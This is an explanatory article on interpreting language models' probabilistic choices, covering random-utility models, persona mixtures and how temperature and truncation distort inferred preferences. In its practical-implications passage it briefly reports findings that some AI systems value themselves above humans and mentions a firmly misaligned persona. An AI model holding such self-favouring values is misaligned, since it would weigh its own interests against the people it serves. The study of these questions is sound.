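# Interpreting Probabilistic Choices of Language Models: Graded Preference, Mixture of Personas, or Noise

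## What could a 70–30 split in a model's choices mean?

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, usually picking each piece partly at random. If someone asks a model the same either-or question in a hundred separate conversations, it may answer A in seventy of them and B in thirty. An option's choice share is the fraction of answers that go to it. Researchers collect choice shares to find out what models favour, for example which of two jokes, which of two gambles, or which of two people to save in an accident. A 70 percent share for A could mean that the model has one mild preference for A, that it speaks as several characters who disagree but are each sure of the answer, or that a large part of the split is noise.

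"Preference" here means a pattern in choices and does not imply that a model wants or experiences anything. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) also use the word to describe a pattern in choices. They say a model behaves "as if" it had an ordering of the options, and they make no claim about the mechanism. Even in this sense, a model's choices may be too unstable to count as a preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility for choices over economic trade-offs.

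### How a model arrives at an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with only four candidates to follow the words "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter.

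The software must now choose one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would write "all" on every run. The more common method is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the draw as a lookup. Each token has a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. The software generates a pseudo-random number in that interval and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If A has the stretch from 0 to 0.70 and B has the rest, a draw of 0.52 gives A and a draw of 0.81 gives B.

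Everything before the draw is ordinary arithmetic. With the same text, the same model and the same numerical conditions, the logits are the same each time. For a one-letter answer, then, the 70–30 split already exists as a pair of probabilities before any random number enters, and a hundred runs only estimate it. (Commercial servers can add small numerical differences of their own, and the operator can reshape the probabilities through settings such as temperature.)

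After the draw, the new token is added to the text and the model computes logits for the next one. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the possible continuations as a branching tree, with each run following one path. If the model immediately answers with one letter, a single draw determines the answer. Some experiments let the model reason in writing first; *Incoherent Values?* (2026) includes prompts with and without this step. Written reasoning requires many draws before the letter, so two runs may diverge long before either reaches its answer.

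A fresh conversation normally contains no trace of earlier ones, so asking a model a question in a hundred fresh conversations is like tossing the same weighted coin a hundred times. Choices made within one conversation are not independent in this way, because the model can see its earlier ones. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models had to choose between two actions with stated probabilities, ten times in a row, with their earlier choices in view. All six showed systematic patterns, such as alternating between the actions or filling a quota, that independent draws would not produce.

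### Forced choices and personas

Much of the evidence on model preferences comes from forced-choice questions, which require the model to pick one of the listed options and offer no way to abstain. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of statements, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked the model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they presented each pair in both orders and combined the counts.

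The format makes answers easy to count, but it also requires a letter from a model that is indifferent between the options or has no view of them. That letter looks the same as one that reflects a preference.

Researchers can also read the split directly from the model's probabilities instead of counting its answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) takes the probabilities of the two answer labels, "1" and "2", and rescales them to add up to one. These labels held nearly all of the probability the models returned, so the rescaling changed little.

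*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, uses "persona" to mean a character that a model learns to simulate from its training text. These characters draw on real people, fictional characters and the AI systems of science fiction. Further training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character that chatbot users mostly meet. According to the persona selection model, training leaves a probability distribution over versions of the Assistant rather than a single fixed character, and both chance and the content of the conversation affect which version appears.

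Shanahan and colleagues had earlier illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot "thinks of" an object, answers yes-or-no questions, and finally names an object that fits its answers. If the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a model likewise holds a set of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They take no position on whether anything inside the model corresponds to the separate characters.

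### Three ways to reach exactly 70–30

On the graded-preference reading, the model has a single score for each option, and A's score is slightly higher, but randomness sometimes leads the model to choose the other option. In a logit model, a standard formula for such choices, A's share is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the utility gap, the difference between the two scores. A share of 0.70 requires a gap of ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Mazeika and colleagues interpret their choice shares with a closely related formula.

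Softmax has the same mathematical form as the logit model, so at the standard temperature of 1, two answer tokens with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 always have logits about 0.85 apart, whatever produced the logits. The gap is therefore not evidence for a graded preference. The graded reading makes the stronger claim that the gap measures how far A stands above B on one scale, and that the same scale governs the model's other choices.

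A mixture of personas can also produce a 70–30 split, even if none of them has a mild preference. Suppose that in 70 percent of responses the model answers as a persona that always chooses A, and in the other 30 percent as a persona that always chooses B. The probability of A is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Research on human choice has long drawn this contrast. In a commentary on an earlier study of intransitive preferences, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) compare a model in which preferences vary and responses are free of error with one in which the preference is fixed and the responses are noisy. They reanalysed the choices of 30 people, each of whom had compared ten pairs of lotteries twenty times. The varying-preference model best explained the choices of six people, and the fixed-preference model those of eight. Neither model fitted another seven, and the data were inconclusive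 for the remaining nine. Almost a third of the cases were therefore unresolved even with 200 choices per person, and a single split on a single pair provides far less information.

Under the noise reading, a 70–30 split combines a firm preference with chance. Suppose the model firmly favours A in 40 percent of draws and in effect tosses a fair coin in the other 60 percent. A's share is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Chawla and colleagues include a similar coin-toss term in their statistical model because language models often refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical cases, and may say that they are picking at random.

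A model told to choose equally between two actions may not behave like a fair coin, though. When the prompt in *Do Language Models Mix?* gave models this instruction and told them to answer at once, one action received 66.5 percent of the choices from Qwen3.8, 75.2 percent from Gemma 4 and 81.0 percent from Nemotron. A split near 70–30 can therefore come from a model that is following an instruction to choose equally, but doing so poorly.

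More than one of these readings can also be true at once. Suppose a model chooses between A and B at random with equal odds in a fifth of draws, and has a graded preference of 75–25 for A in the rest. A's share is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7, so the 70–30 split alone cannot rule out this mixture or any of the single readings.

### What each reading predicts beyond the number

The readings begin to differ when A becomes more attractive and B stays the same. *Incoherent Values?* has a suitable design for testing this, in which the model compares successive tiers of one option with a fixed alternative. The table shows how A's share changes from 70 percent as A's score rises. In the mixture case, all the personas that choose B are assumed to switch to A when its score has risen by 1.5.

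| Improvement in A's score | Graded preference | Persona mixture | Firm preference plus coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 86% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 95% | 100% | 70% |
| 3 | 98% | 100% | 70% |

As A becomes more attractive, its share rises smoothly under a graded preference and jumps under a mixture of personas. Under the noise reading, its share stays at 70 percent, because the firm draws already go to A and the coin tosses don't depend on how good A is. If A became clearly worse than B, its share would fall only to 30 percent. Real data are likely to be messier. If the B-choosing personas switch to A at many different points, their jumps blur into a rise that looks graded, and a very attractive option might make coin tosses less frequent.

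The three readings also differ in how often answers to different questions go together. Suppose the model also chooses between options C and D, and picks C 70 percent of the time. On the graded reading, a separate draw settles each question, so the model picks both A and C in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of conversations. On the persona reading, the figure is 70 percent if the personas that favour A are the same ones that favour C. On the coin-tossing reading, it is 49 percent if each question has its own chance of a toss, and 55 percent if whole conversations are either firm or random. A result close to 70 percent would be evidence for personas, but 49 percent would not rule them out, since the personas that favour A may overlap only partly with those that favour C.

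This test can mistake chance for a persona. To link two answers, the researcher has to collect them in one conversation, which makes the first answer part of the model's input for the second. Language models tend to continue in the same vein as the preceding text, as Shanahan and colleagues note, so the first answer might have been pure chance and the second merely consistent with it. Separate conversations avoid this problem, but the answers can then no longer be linked, and the researcher has to look for indirect traces of personas in the choice shares for many pairs of options. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) run a check of this type on 20 language models in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*.

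Rewording the question gives a further test. Song and colleagues wrote the same gambles in six formats, for instance giving the chance of winning as 7/24 or 29.16% and the prize as 5.00, 5.00 dollars or $5.00. A graded preference between the gambles themselves should change little under such rewording. So should a persona mixture, unless the new wording makes one persona more likely to appear. The noise component is more likely to change, because choices that look random may come from a habit. If the model takes whichever option comes first in the 60 percent of draws without a firm preference, A's share is 100 percent when A comes first and 40 percent when it comes second. Averaging over the two orders, a routine precaution, gives 70 percent and hides the habit.

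If a 70–30 split shifts when the question is reworded, that is still only weak evidence against a real preference. The utility gap behind the split is just 0.85, so a rewording that adds 0.85 to B's score makes the split even. The same change would lower a 98 percent share only to about 95 percent.

### Why the difference matters in practice

Claims about what a model values rest on large numbers of sampled choices. Mazeika and colleagues took 500 outcomes, collected choices between them from 23 models and fitted one set of utilities to each model. Their findings include cases in which AI systems value themselves above humans. Such utilities describe the model if choice shares reflect graded preferences, but if the shares reflect a mixture of personas, the utilities are averages that may not match any persona's view. Developers would also need different remedies, shifting a mild overall leaning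 in the first case and making one firmly misaligned persona appear less often in the second.

As Chawla and colleagues note, a chatbot user "only receives one sampled response". If a hundred people ask for advice on the same dilemma and thirty get B, any of the thirty who starts a new conversation has a 70 percent chance of getting A, whichever reading is right. The readings differ on how much weight the original B answer deserves. On the graded reading, it is the less likely result of a fairly close call. On the persona reading, it comes from a character that firmly holds to B and may give matching advice on related questions for the rest of the conversation. On the noise reading, all thirty B answers came from coin flips, and so did thirty of the seventy A answers.

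## How does a random-utility model turn choice shares into strengths of preference?

On the graded reading, a 70 percent share for A means that the language model ranks A a little above B, and the size of the share indicates how much. Psychologists and economists use random-utility models to convert shares into strengths of preference. In such a model, each option's utility varies from one choice to the next, and the chooser picks the option with the highest utility at that moment. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) writes the utility as V + ε, where V is systematic and ε is an error term. Researchers can't observe V and ε separately in a human chooser, so the strength they infer from a share depends on the distribution they assume for ε.

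### Two formulas for the same split

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone studied how people compare such things as the heaviness of weights and the seriousness of crimes. In 1927 he proposed that ε follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each option has its own mean utility μ and its own variance σ². If the two utilities vary independently, their difference is also normal, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB². A wins whenever the difference is positive, so

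P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Φ(0.524) is 0.70, so a 70–30 split means that the two mean utilities differ by 0.524 standard deviations of the utility difference. If both options have a variance of 1, that standard deviation is √2 and the gap between the means is 0.74. If A has a variance of 1 and B a variance of 9, the standard deviation is √10 and the gap is 1.66. We can't tell which gap is right from one share, because it gives us only one equation for two means and two variances. The variances matter only when the same options appear in many comparisons, where a large variance in one option brings all its shares closer to 50 percent.

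In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula. Each option has a positive worth w, and P(A over B) = wA / (wA + wB). In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same form from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Taking s = ln w as the score gives P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(sA − sB)), which is the logit model from the previous section. For a 70–30 split, the ratio of the worths is 7 to 3 and the difference in scores is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. All options share one noise distribution, so there are no variances to estimate.

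The gaps of 0.74 and 0.85 are in different units. In the Bradley–Terry model, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81, so a gap of 0.85 is 0.47 standard deviations. In Thurstone's model, the gap of 0.74 is 0.52 standard deviations. In both models, then, a 70–30 split corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation.

Both formulas also predict the shares for other pairs. Suppose B also beats a third option C by 70–30. The gaps add up, so A should beat C in 84.5 percent of choices under Bradley–Terry and in 85.3 percent under Thurstone with equal variances. Telling the two apart would take several thousand answers, and for most purposes the choice between them matters little. Allowing unequal variances matters much more. Thurstone's model then allows A to beat C in any share of choices above 70 percent and rules out only lower shares, such as 60 percent.

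### Utilities for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used Thurstone's model with a separate mean and variance for each outcome. Their 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 23 language models, 18 with downloadable weights and 5 proprietary. The smallest had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest open one had 405 billion.

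Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to practically ask about. The researchers started with a random set of pairs in which each outcome appeared equally often, and fitted the model to the answers. They then repeatedly added pairs whose estimated mean utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They asked most prompts ten times at a temperature of 1, so each pair received twenty answers across its two orders. If fourteen of the twenty go to A, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from 48 to 86 percent, and the logit gap could range from about zero to 1.8. The precision of the fitted utilities comes from combining thousands of such pairs.

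Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. More capable models gave answers that were more lopsided and more consistent across the two orders. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle in a randomly chosen triple fell below 1 percent. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out comparisons more accurately for larger models.

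Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models form coherent value systems, "suggesting the emergence of genuine internal utilities".

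These results are good evidence that the larger models have a fairly stable ordering of outcomes, but weaker evidence for the graded reading, which also requires the distances between utilities to predict the sizes of the shares. To compute accuracy, the researchers recorded only which option had the majority in each pair. A 70–30 split and a 99–1 split therefore count equally, as long as the utilities rank the majority option higher. This accuracy is also likely to rise as answers become more lopsided, since fewer pairs are close to a tie.

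A persona mixture could pass the same tests. Suppose that 70 percent of answers come from a persona that ranks A over B over C, and 30 percent from one with the reverse ranking. The majority choices contain no cycle, and a single set of utilities predicts every majority choice. But A beats C in only 70 percent of answers, while the Bradley–Terry model predicts 84.5 percent from the other two shares. Thurstone's model with free variances can fit all three shares as closely as one likes, so even a good fit to the shares would not rule out the mixture. Ruling it out would require comparisons with more options.

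Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether changes in presentation affected the utilities. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the mean utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings and several sets of option labels, and the correlation across temperatures exceeded 0.99. But changes of scale don't affect a correlation. If a new phrasing doubled every utility gap, turning 70–30 splits into 84–16 splits, the correlation would still be perfect.

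The most widely noticed findings depend on the distances between utilities. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country, then found the numbers of people at which two countries had equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. A mild preference can produce such a rate. Suppose that a model picks one Japanese life over one American life in 70 percent of answers, and also picks ten American lives over one in only 70 percent. If the variances are equal, equal shares imply equal gaps in utility, so one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives. The ten-to-one rate then reflects the model's weak response to numbers as much as any view about nationality.

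### When a model always answers "A"

Even the most capable models sometimes chose the same letter in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which the Thurstonian fit treats as a utility gap of zero. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is correct, because always choosing one letter is a way for a model to express indifference when it can't abstain. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging also made the utilities more accurate on held-out pairs for a wide range of models.

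A model can show this pattern without being completely indifferent, because a pull towards one letter produces it whenever the pull is stronger than the preference. Suppose a model's logits favour option A by 0.85 on content, which alone would give A a 70 percent share, and whichever option comes first gains another 3. A's share is then 98 percent when it comes first and 10 percent when it comes second. The average is 54 percent, which looks close to a tie and corresponds to a gap of only 0.17. Averaging the logit gaps instead of the shares would cancel the pull and recover the full 0.85.

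### Softmax sampling as a random-utility model

Researchers can sometimes read a language model's scores directly, which they can't do with a human chooser. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster prove that sampling from a softmax is exactly a logit random-utility model. They model the noise with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Each token i has the utility u_i + τε_i, where u_i is its logit, τ is the temperature and ε_i is an independent draw from this distribution.

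1. Token i wins if its utility exceeds that of every other token j, which means that ε_j < (u_i − u_j)/τ + ε_i for every j.
2. For a fixed value of ε_i, the shocks of the other tokens are independent, so the probability that all these inequalities hold is the product of their separate probabilities.
3. Averaging this product over all values of ε_i gives 1/K, where K is the sum of exp((u_j − u_i)/τ) over the whole vocabulary, including i itself. This is the softmax probability of token i.

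With two tokens, a logit gap of ln(7/3) and a temperature of 1, K is 1 + 3/7 = 10/7, so the token with the higher logit has probability 1/K = 0.70. Raising the temperature makes the shocks larger relative to the gap, which moves both tokens' probabilities closer to 0.5.

The proof concerns probabilities and does not describe how the software picks a token. The lookup that Hydari and Iqbal describe uses a single random number rather than a separate shock for each token. Any given token has the same probability under both procedures, so a record of choices could not show which one was used.

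The proof also does not show that logits are values, because it applies to any next-token distribution. In the textbook example of "So long and thanks for", "all" gets a utility 0.3 higher than "the", but this only reflects which word usually comes next. The proof applies equally to a model that gives one answer in a history quiz a 70 percent probability. Any list of positive probabilities fits the formula, since their logarithms can serve as the logits. The result is therefore consistent with any pattern of choices, including one produced by personas with firm but conflicting preferences.

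Buchanan and Foster treat stable preferences as something to test, and call their conditions "not mechanical consequences of the architecture". Their substantive assumption is that a label's logit is u_i = κV_i + ζ, where V_i is the utility of the option behind the label and ζ is a shift that affects all tokens in a prompt equally and so cancels out. The scale κ converts utility into logits and must stay the same across prompts. The logit gap in one question then limits the possible gaps in others.

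They tested it on twelve models that chose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in at least 86 percent of cases for every model, and in all cases for four of them. Both results again concern the direction of preference. The models did less well where the size of the gap in preference mattered, since adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changed the odds between the original two.

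### Two meanings of noise

In this proof, ε is the random draw at decoding, and running the same prompt again produces a new draw. Researchers also use ε for everything that affects choices but is missing from their formula. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, use it in this second sense. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone and cancellation terms. They set the temperature to 0, which amounts to greedy decoding and should give the same answer each time. They still fitted a logit model, explaining that its random part reflects unobserved variation across the 240 choices.

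In such a study, a 70 percent probability from the fitted formula means that, across many different choices with the same calculated gap, the model takes the favoured room about seven times out of ten. In the other three, something outside the formula, such as a particular combination of features, changes the outcome. Asking any one of these questions a hundred times should still produce the same room every time.

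Dividing the weight of a feature by the weight of the price gives the model's willingness to pay for that feature. For club access, the estimates were HK$1,874 for Llama, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$849 for Gemini, compared with HK$437 in Masiero and colleagues' 2015 study of hotel guests. Repeating the experiment at a temperature of 0.7 gave broadly similar values, as expected if the noise came mainly from differences between the questions.

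Random-utility models measure the strength of a preference by how often choices go against it, so they need some choices that do. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, it took the cheaper room every time. The logit estimate failed because a larger weight on price always improved the fit, which left no finite solution. Choices this consistent show how the chooser ranks the options but not how strongly it prefers one to another.

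Buchanan and Foster can separate the two kinds of noise in the seven models with downloadable weights. They read the logits from a single pass through the model, so decoding adds no randomness, and any scatter around the fitted formula shows where the formula is wrong. The formula accounts for 89 to 98 percent of the variance in the logit gaps. The Thurstonian fit by Mazeika and colleagues combines both kinds of noise in the same variances. A large σ² for an outcome could mean that answers about it vary from run to run, or that they are steady but depend on the alternative in a way a single utility cannot capture.

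### Equal shares and unequal strengths

To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that utility is V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is risk aversion. They measure how strongly the logit gap responds to differences in return and in risk. The response to return gives κ, the number of logit units per unit of utility, and the ratio of the two responses gives β.

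The estimates of κ range from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, a factor of almost forty. The study's sample question offers a choice between a 5 percent return with a standard deviation of 10 percent and a 12 percent return with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The table shows how these differences in κ affect choices by applying the fitted formula to this question for five of the models. Each percentage point of return adds one unit of utility before the β term is subtracted.

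| Model | κ | β | Utility gap in favour of the riskier portfolio | Predicted share for the riskier portfolio | Utility gap needed for a 70–30 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.0045 | 5.1 | 99.95% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.632 | 0.0033 | 5.6 | 97% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.0048 | 5.0 | 69% | 5.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 2.2 | 55% | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 3.2 | 53% | 22.0 |

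Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 70B have almost the same risk aversion and utility gap, but one would choose the riskier portfolio practically every time and the other in 69 percent of answers. The same 70–30 split corresponds to a utility gap of 0.6 units in Gemma 4 and 22 units in Llama 3.1 8B. Returns in the experiment ranged only from 2 to 18 percent. If two portfolios had those two returns and equal risk, the formula predicts that Llama 3.1 8B would choose the higher return in only 62 percent of answers.

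A low κ has at least two possible explanations. The model may respond weakly to portfolios in particular, or it may spread its probabilities more evenly on every kind of question. Portfolio choices alone cannot distinguish between these. Training can also change κ while the intended preference stays the same. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk aversion but with target κ values of 1, 2 and 4, and afterwards measured 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99. When answers are sampled, only κ divided by the temperature can be estimated from them. If a company does not disclose the temperature, nobody can work out κ from the answers.

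Ratios such as β avoid the scale problem. Multiplying every logit gap by the same number changes the responses to return and risk equally, so β stays the same. It ranges from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. If a portfolio returns 5 percent and its standard deviation rises from 10 to 20 percent, these values imply that about 0.9 percentage points of extra return would offset the added risk for Qwen3 8B, and about 4.1 for Ministral. Willingness to pay is also a ratio, so amounts in Hong Kong dollars can be compared across models even if some choose more randomly than others.

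A ratio can still change with the wording of the question. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact format, Ministral's risk aversion fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, just below Gemma 4's, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three formats they tried. In the hotel study, Llama 3.3 70B's willingness to pay for club access dropped from HK$1,874 to HK$864 when Reusens and colleagues omitted breakfast and evening cocktails from the description. Some of that drop may be reasonable, since the shorter description lists fewer benefits, but the two portfolio formats contained the same numbers.

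## What do temperature and truncation do to an inferred preference?

Sampling settings can turn a 70–30 split into 85–15 or 60–40 without any change to the model or the question. Temperature divides every logit by a fixed number before the softmax step. Truncation deletes unlikely tokens before the draw. Both can change the choice share, and therefore any utility gap that a researcher calculates from it.

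### Temperature and one-letter answers

If g is the gap between the logits of the two answer labels, A's share at temperature T is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

If A's share is p at a temperature of 1, the same formula gives it a share of p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)) at temperature T. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a share of 0.70 becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5 percent. At T = 2 the exponent is 1/2, and the 0.70 share falls to 60.4 percent. At T = 0, which means greedy decoding, the model always chooses A.

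| Temperature | A's share | Gap inferred from the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | infinite |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 1.69 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 60.4% | 0.42 |

The inferred gap is g/T, so halving the temperature doubles it. A stays ahead at every temperature, and the ratio of one gap to another stays the same. But the same model's inferred gap is twice as large at T = 0.5 as at T = 1, so a reader who doesn't know the temperatures could mistake this for a difference between two models. Draws follow the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) calls this unbiased sampling.

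Low temperatures also make the strength of a preference harder to measure. At T = 0, a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split both become 100–0, so only the ranking is left. At T = 0.5, a 90–10 split becomes 98.8–1.2. Twenty sampled answers would then all pick the more likely option 78 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent at T = 1.

A temperature sweep, which repeats a question at several temperatures, cannot distinguish a graded preference from a mixture of personas when the answer is a single letter. Temperature acts only on the final logits, and a 70–30 split at T = 1 puts the two answers' logits 0.85 apart, however the model produced them. The 70 percent share therefore becomes 84.5 percent at T = 0.5 and 60.4 percent at T = 2, whether it came from a graded preference, a mixture of two firm personas, or a firm preference combined with a coin toss. At T = 0 the minority persona's answer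 never appears, so the model seems to have one firm preference.

High temperatures cause a different problem by spreading probability over the whole vocabulary. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures this with a completeness index, the probability that the drawn token is one of the listed labels. Suppose the vocabulary also contains 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit 15 below A's. At T = 1 the two labels together hold 98 percent of the probability, but at T = 2 they hold only 3 percent, so most answers would be gibberish. If a researcher discarded those answers, A's share of the rest would still be 60.4 percent.

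The 1/T rule applies to one prompt at a time and can fail when a researcher averages answers over option orders or wordings. In the earlier example, the content favours A by 0.85 and whichever option comes first gains 3. A's average share over the two orders is 51 percent at T = 0.5, 54 percent at T = 1 and 56 percent at T = 2. The gap inferred from these averages grows from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.26 as T rises, although the gap in each order shrinks.

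When choices are averaged over several wordings, lowering the temperature can reverse the ranking of two options. If the model chooses A 95 percent of the time under one wording and 40 percent under each of two others, A's average share is 58 percent. At T = 0, the model chooses A only under the first wording, so the average drops to 33 percent.

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Three truncation rules are common. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

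Suppose labels A and B hold practically all the probability, and top-p is 0.9. A 70–30 split does not change, because A's 0.70 is below the threshold and top-p therefore keeps B too. In a 92–8 split, A reaches the threshold by itself, so top-p removes B and the split becomes 100–0. The logit gap is ln(92/8), or 2.44, but the gap estimated from the answers is infinite, because no finite gap produces a share of 100 percent. An 89–11 split, with a gap of 2.09, would also stay the same under top-p.

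| Rule | 70–30 becomes | 92–8 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 1 | 100–0 | 100–0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 70–30 | 92–8 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 70–30 | 100–0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 70–30 | 100–0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 70–30 | 92–8 |

The order in which software applies temperature and truncation can also matter. At T = 0.3, a 70–30 split between A and B becomes 94–6. If the software then applies top-p at 0.9, it removes B. If it applies top-p first, it keeps both options, and B has a 6 percent chance after the temperature is applied.

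Like temperature, truncation has the same effect under all three readings. If 8 percent of one-letter answers are B, top-p at 0.9 removes them all, whether they come from a persona that always picks B or from a graded preference for A.

A result of 100–0 is therefore better reported as a minimum gap than as an infinite one. If a hundred answers all go to A, B's share is probably below 3 percent, which implies a gap of at least 3.5. If top-p was 0.9, B's share before truncation could have been as high as 10 percent, and the gap as small as 2.2.

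### When the model reasons before it answers

The simple formula no longer holds when the model writes out its reasoning, because temperature then acts on every token of the reasoning as well as on the final letter. In Sun and Zhang's framework, the text a run has produced determines the probability of each answer. An answer's overall share is the average of its probability over all runs. Temperature changes which texts appear and also sharpens or flattens the answer probabilities at the end of each one.

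Suppose A has a 90 percent chance at the point where half the runs choose an answer, and a 50 percent chance at that point in the other half. A's average share is 70 percent. At T = 0.5, the 90 percent chance rises to 98.8 percent and the 50 percent chance stays the same. If the two kinds of run remain equally common, A's share rises to 74.4 percent, well below the 84.5 percent that the formula gives for a one-letter answer.

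The change in the reasoning can matter more. Suppose the first word of the reasoning determines the argument, and the argument determines the answer. In the first case, seven first words with a probability of 10 percent each lead to A, and one with a probability of 30 percent leads to B. In the second case, ten first words are equally likely, and seven lead to A and three to B. The table shows A's share in both cases and for a one-letter answer.

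| Temperature | One-letter answer | Seven openings for A, one for B | Ten equal openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 43.8% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 80.2% | 70% |

Suppose seven openings lead to A and one leads to B, but the one leading to B is the most likely single opening. Lowering the temperature then makes B the favourite, and at T = 0 the model always chooses B. If there are instead ten equally likely openings, changing the temperature has no effect as long as it stays above zero. These results depend on how the probability is spread over the openings, which could be the same for a graded preference as for a set of personas. A temperature sweep over reasoned answers therefore reveals more about the reasoning than a sweep over single letters, but neither identifies which interpretation is correct.

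### Two published sweeps

Mazeika and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind and found correlations above 0.99 across temperatures. They also varied the number of answers per prompt, which affected the mean utilities more than temperature did, particularly for GPT-4o.

Because the models answered with one letter, the formula makes a high correlation likely. Changing the temperature mostly stretches or shrinks all the gaps between outcomes by the same factor, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Having too few answers lowers the correlation by adding a different random error to each outcome. The result supports the ranking of outcomes, but a mixture of personas would also have produced a high correlation.

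In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as vibes and life expectancy. They placed the questions in five contexts, including a news article and a Reddit post, and varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The outcome was less predictable here because the model could reason for up to 768 tokens before each choice.

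Temperature had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 150 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about seven or eight at the usual 5 percent threshold. Changing the context had a significant effect in 22 of 60 comparisons on the same model. For these questions, temperature seems to have had little effect on which country the model favoured.

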